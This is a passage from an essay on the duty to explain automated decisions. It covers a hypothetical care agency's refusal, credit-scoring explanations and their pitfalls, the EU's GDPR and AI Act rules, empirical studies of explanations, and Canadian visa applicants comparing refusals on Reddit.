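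Adapting is also not always good for the person who does it. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it identified. According to news reports, there were about 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, and the students did not see the evidence against them. Pamuk points out that if the department had told a student which phrases had led it to revoke her visa, other students could have protected themselves by avoiding those phrases. The explanation would have helped them but also discouraged them from speaking freely, whereas a justification of the policy would have given them reasons they could dispute.

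A defender could add adaptation to the framework, as later researchers added neglect. Reasons would then inform three responses instead of two, and the defence would still hold.

### A correct decision that nobody can change

The defence faces a harder test when someone cannot use the reasons for anything. Suppose a man with a few weeks to live asks the only care agency in his area for a night carer. The agency has enough carers for 20 of its 30 applicants, and its software ranks him 24th. The agency turns him down, and he asks why. The ranking is accurate, the rule behind it is fair, and an appeal would only confirm the result. He is too ill to move elsewhere and will not live long enough to apply again or to vote.

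Rubel and colleagues discuss a similar real case. In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her flat. A screening program called CrimSAFE reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, but did not show her or the building's manager what was in it. The manager refused him, although he had never been convicted of a crime. Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo had a claim to know why, even if knowing could not help her. But the decision was wrong, and that may be why readers feel she deserved an answer. The case of the man who wants a carer is a cleaner test because the agency has made no mistake.

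None of the writers discusses his case, but their arguments suggest different answers.

| Argument | Does the agency owe him reasons? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | Only as one of a large group | He cannot use them, but most people in his position could |
| Kim and Routledge | Probably not | The agency has not wronged him and may not have needed his consent |
| Binns and Lazar | Yes, though publishing them may be enough | The agency has power over him whether or not he can resist it |
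| Rubel and colleagues | Yes, unless something more important outweighs his claim | He has an interest in understanding what has happened to him |
| Karlan and Kugelberg | Probably not | The explanation would not expose an unjustified decision |

Vredenburgh's argument suggests a practical reply that Hirschman could make. An agency does not know in advance which of its decisions are correct, so it has to give everyone reasons in order to reach the people who need them. The man would then get his answer, but only because other people might be able to use theirs. If the agency could identify the correct decisions about people with no options, it would not need to give those people reasons.

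Rubel and colleagues give him a claim of his own. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it. They argue that respecting a person's autonomy requires respecting both. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argued that a kind lie can wrong someone even if it doesn't change what they do. Suppose the agency told the man it had no night carers, to spare his feelings. He would do nothing differently, but he would misunderstand one of the last important things to happen to him.

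The weakest step in the argument is the one from lying to keeping silent. Silence need not deceive anyone, and people do not owe a stranger every fact that bears on the stranger's life. But the agency's silence is harder to excuse than a bystander's, because the agency applied a rule to the man and expects him to live with the result.

Rubel and colleagues think someone in his position may need to know only that a program was involved, what its main limitations are and which factors mattered most. A bare explanation, such as his score, would give him almost no way to judge whether the agency had treated him fairly. He would also need the justification, for example that the agency gives priority to people at risk of choking because they could die without a carer, and that 20 of them had applied.

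### The price of each answer

Anyone who thinks the agency owes him this must accept that reasons can be worth paying for even when they improve no decision. Suppose giving proper reasons for a refusal costs £10, and the agency correctly refuses 10,000 requests a year. It would spend £100,000 a year on reasons, enough to pay for 4,000 hours of care at £25 an hour. The agency can reduce the cost by publishing its rules and sending a short letter. Rubel and colleagues also allow other considerations to outweigh his claim to reasons. They compare this claim to medical consent, where a doctor has to describe a treatment even though few patients refuse it afterward.

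The same answer applies to human decisions. A caseworker who ranked the 30 applicants by hand would owe the man just as much, and Vredenburgh says that her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms. Including human decisions meets Karlan and Kugelberg's complaint about singling out automated ones, but it makes the duty much broader. The answer also means that greater accuracy could never remove the duty entirely, because people would still want to know why even if a program made no mistakes.

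Anyone who thinks the agency owes the man nothing can keep Hirschman's scheme, with adaptation added, and treat reasons as a tool. But then people's claim to reasons depends on what they can do with them, so a borrower who could go to four other lenders would have a stronger claim than a man with nowhere else to go. Someone who holds this view can consistently accept that and argue that the agency should spend the £100,000 on carers. They can also condemn the kind lie by adding a rule against deception that does not require anyone to volunteer reasons.

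That position is coherent, but it becomes uncomfortable once the man has asked. An official who must not lie but need not answer would have to tell him that the agency knows the reason and will not give it, which is hard to defend when the answer would take two minutes. At least where reasons take this little effort to give, the better view is that the agency owes them to him, so the framework is incomplete as an account of what organisations owe people. Hirschman set out to explain how organisations recover from decline, and answering the man would not help the agency recover.

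## Do the explanations people receive help them act?

The man who asked for a night carer could do nothing with an explanation, but most people who receive one have more options. A refused borrower may be able to change her circumstances, correct an error, challenge the lender's rule or go to another lender. What the lender tells her determines which of these she can do.

### One refusal, three explanations

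Suppose another borrower applies to the lender that deducts 40 points for some postcodes and approves anyone who scores at least 600. The lender calculates her score as follows.

| Factor | Rule | Her details | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | The same for everyone | | 470 |
| Income | 5 points for each £1,000 | £30,000 | +150 |
| Time in current job | 10 points for each year | 3 years | +30 |
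| Debt | Minus 5 points for each £1,000 | £6,000 | −30 |
| Postcode | Minus 40 points in some areas | In one of these areas | −40 |
| Total | | | 580 |

She is 20 points short. The lender could give her the principal reasons for the refusal, such as "income too low". It could give her a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £4,000 higher". Or it could show her the whole model, which here is the table above.

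| Explanation | Change something | Correct an error | Challenge the rule | Go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | She knows her income counted against her, but not how much more she needs | Only if the error concerns a reason on the list | Only if the lender lists her postcode | She can't tell how close she came |
| Counterfactual about income | She has a target of £34,000 | Only if the error concerns her income | She does not learn about the postcode | She can guess that she came close, so a slightly less strict lender might accept her |
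| Whole model, with her details | She can pick the easiest change | She can check every entry | She can object to the deduction | She can look for a lender that ignores postcodes, if other lenders publish their rules |

Suppose she has already repaid £4,000 of her debt, but the lender's records are out of date. Her correct score is 600, and she should have got the loan. If the lender tells her only about her income, she may spend a year trying to get a pay rise she doesn't need.

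Without the postcode deduction she would have scored 620, so the lender could just as truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she lived somewhere else. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactuals usually concern whatever is easiest to change. A lender that uses them may therefore leave out factors that borrowers cannot change, and borrowers may wrongly conclude that the result was within their control.

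Principal reasons can be better at exposing such a rule. Official American guidance suggests that a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. If those who only just passed lost an average of 5 points for their postcodes and she lost 40, the lender should list her postcode as a reason. She could do little about it as a borrower, but she could complain to a regulator or a newspaper.

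### Why following the advice can fail

The borrower with the £34,000 target might look for a better-paid job. If she finds one at exactly that salary, she gains 20 points for income but loses all 30 for time in her current job, and her score falls to 570. If she stays for another year and gets a rise of only £2,000, she reaches 600. The lender's advice was accurate about its model, but it was based on the assumption that her income could change while everything else stayed the same. Barocas and colleagues list this among the assumptions that people who recommend such explanations tend to overlook.

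Another assumption is that the lender can tell which change is smallest. To compare an extra £4,000 of income with two more years in a job, the lender needs a common scale, which it usually derives from the spread of its own data. One lender might treat an extra $5,000 a year as equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor with different customers might use $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for a particular borrower. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may find it easy to wait two years and impossible to earn £4,000 more, while someone with a job offer may find the opposite.

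The advice may also conflict with other parts of a borrower's life. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance but learns that he should stay in his current job to qualify for credit. A lender could account for such conflicts only if it knew about people's health, families and plans. Borrowers might reasonably not want to share this information, especially since a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in their interests.

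Advice can also go out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models. If the lender raises its threshold to 620 while the borrower is working towards £34,000, she will have met a target that no longer applies. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that a borrower who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would make the advice much more useful, but it would also oblige lenders to accept some people who are poor risks according to their newer models. Lenders might respond by setting very cautious targets.

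Some changes also help an applicant only up to a point. A model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job higher than those who have spent five, so a borrower told to stay in her job longer would hurt her chances if she stayed too long. A lender also sets the interest rate, and it could tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan without telling her how to qualify for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues worry that lenders can use this discretion over what to disclose to increase their profits.

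An interactive tool would give the borrower more control, because she could try different incomes and debts and choose for herself. But if the tool displayed the new score each time, she could work out the entire formula for a rule as simple as this one from her original score and one change to each of the four factors. Barocas and colleagues expect companies that want to keep their models secret to avoid such tools. Few borrowers could find the important factors in a full account of a model that uses hundreds of them.

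### What the law requires

For decades, American credit laws have required lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing someone credit. The adverse-action notice must state the specific, actual reasons, in practice no more than four, and may not leave out a principal one. But according to Barocas and colleagues, the official interpretation lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If a model counts both very short and very long periods against applicants, someone who is refused cannot tell whether a longer or shorter period would help.

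If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report. The borrower can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. For the woman whose repaid debt is still on file, this is probably more useful than the list of reasons.

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it did.

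A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had judged by automated means that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how it had reached that judgment, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that, according to the Austrian court handling the case, indicated very good credit, so the information she received suggested that she should have got the contract.

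An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her own data and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. To check whether the company was telling the truth, she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her own. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses that Barocas and colleagues describe.

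According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. If the company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This also lets the regulator or court check an explanation that the person could not check alone.

Enforcing the right can take years. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice told the Austrian courts how to interpret the law and sent the case back for them to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. Other courts in the EU must follow the ruling, so later cases should be quicker. Even so, few people would go to court over a phone contract, and someone who needs a loan this month cannot wait for a judgment.

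Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to reach further. It lets people ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies even if a human made the final choice, such as a recruiter who clicked "confirm". But it covers only significant decisions that rely on certain "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, and only when the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

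The EU amended the act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the main rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026, but the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

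Some people may have to wait longer. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A supermarket chain that bought its hiring program in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86.

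### Feeling fairly treated and getting a different result

Researchers have mostly studied what people think of explanations, which is easier to measure than what people achieve with them. In Yurrita Semperena's experiment, for example, 267 participants considered a loan approval process with high or low stakes. Explanations and a way to appeal made the process seem fairer, but human oversight had no clear effect. None of the participants were applying for a real loan.

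In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises most earlier research for treating explanations as ends in themselves, and argues that researchers should study them in relation to people's right to contest decisions. Like Kolářová and Schmude, Yurrita also wants explanations to cover the rationale behind a system.

Some evidence suggests that people can understand enough to question a rule. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained to 30 people an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work and decide what support to offer them. Being a woman or a foreign citizen could lower a person's predicted chances. Each participant received the same information,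 either as text, in conversation or through an interactive display.

Afterwards, the participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, though those who understood it better gave more detailed arguments. Conversation was a good way to engage them and find out what they had understood. Everyone received an explanation, so the study can't show how much they would have understood without one. They also discussed a fictional job-seeker with a researcher who gave them full attention, whereas a real job-seeker would usually get a letter and have to worry about paying her own rent.

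Legal experts have trouble with some explanations too. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues collected nine questionnaires from legal experts and interviewed six about explanations of an automated credit decision. One of the explanation methods, SHAP, calculates how much each factor raised or lowered the result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They judged whether an explanation complied with the GDPR largely by whether it would help people use their rights. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but a borrower without legal training is unlikely to find the same explanations easier to understand.

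More recently, in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with explanations from imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in classes. They identified 60 actions, which relied on 12 kinds of information. Some actions were practical, such as phoning a pharmacist. Others were changes of mind, as when a doctor said, "I think I would trust the application more."

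Counting increased trust in a system as an action makes sense for a doctor, who has to decide whether to rely on it. But a refused borrower who comes to trust the lender more still has no loan. The doctors and teachers were using AI to make decisions about other people, and an explanation that helps them may not help the patient or student much.

Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, suggest that this imbalance is common. Companies have a reason to make explanations useful to the people who make decisions with their software, but less reason to help the people affected challenge those decisions. They argue that affected people may often need information about their legal rights. For example, many insured Americans don't know that an outside expert can review an insurer's refusal to cover treatment. A patient whose insurer has refused might benefit more from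 learning this than from a chart of the factors behind the refusal.

A lender could test whether its explanations help people act. Suppose it sends 500 refused borrowers a friendly letter with the two main reasons for the refusal, and another 500, chosen at random, a plainer letter with the data it used and instructions for correcting any errors. In the first group, 70% say the lender treated them fairly and 20 people get a loan within a year. In the second group, 55% say they were treated fairly and 60 people get a loan. A lender that measured only perceived fairness would choose the friendly letter, although three times as many people got a loan after receiving the plainer one. None of the studies described here measured how many people later got a loan.

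### Explanations that people should not trust

Explanations that contain no information can still make people feel better treated. In a 2019 laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a meal-recommendation program on thirty people, who received either no explanation, a real one or an empty one that only sounded like a reason. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. In larger experiments from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

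These people were receiving advice, and someone who has just been refused a loan may be more suspicious. But a person who does trust a bad explanation may not appeal. In the earlier example of an agency that wrongly refused 100 claims, good reasons led all 100 people to appeal, and 90 won. If the agency had instead given false reasons that convinced half of the 100 to accept the refusal, only about 45 would have won.

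*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an explanation can mislead. A lender might cite unstable employment when its model does not consider employment. It might tell a woman that she needs a higher income, a smaller loan and ten more years in her job, while concealing that the model would have approved her if she were a man. Even an honest lender may mislead people, because common versions of the explanation method SHAP rely on random sampling and can identify different factors as important when run twice on the same case.

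The examples are invented, and the paper does not measure how often lenders do such things. CK's case suggests that the risk is real. Dun & Bradstreet described her credit as very good, which did not fit the refusal, so she could see that something was wrong. If the company had sent her an equally false account that matched the refusal, she would have had much less reason to question it.

### Visa applicants in Canada

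When an organisation gives only vague reasons, people sometimes try to work out the real ones together. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies how applicants for temporary visas to Canada do this. The immigration department uses software to sort applications by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some straightforward ones. Officers make all the refusals without seeing the rules the software used, so the vague refusal letters come from them. The software may still affect how long an applicant waits.

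The system is unusually open on paper. The department kept a decision tree, a fairly simple type of model, partly because it is easier to explain than the more complex models an outside reviewer had suggested trying. It also published an assessment of the system's risks, although only nine of the 65 risk questions required a detailed answer. These documents may help an auditor, but a refused applicant cannot learn from them what counted against him.

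Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums and looked closely at the roughly 5% specifically about temporary visas. In one, a user asked about a friend who needed a transit visa for a stop of about four hours in Canada. An officer had refused him because his "assets and financial situation are insufficient". The friend had more money for the whole trip, but had reported only C$1,500 because he thought the form covered just the stop.

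Other users compared experiences and advised applicants to show that they own property, include a letter from an employer approving their leave, and avoid any sign that they hope to settle in Canada. When the official estimate of the waiting time rose from about 210 days to more than 390, users shared how long their own applications had taken. One had heard back after 270 days. Some were trying to plan around a job offer or the birth of a child.

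Most posters wanted to know how to present their next application and were not disputing the refusal, so they were adapting rather than using exit or voice. The forums probably help people with ordinary circumstances most, because someone with an unusual case will find few others to compare it with. Users also exchanged theories that nobody there could check, such as that holding an American visa speeds up an application. Das and colleagues suggest that applicants who tailor their documents to such theories could give officers more to verify and so lengthen the wait for everyone.

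Reddit users are not typical of visa applicants, and the study did not track whether the advice got people a visa. But it shows how much work a vague reason can create. The man with C$1,500 did not know whether he needed more money or only had to mention what he already had, and the officer could have told him in a sentence.
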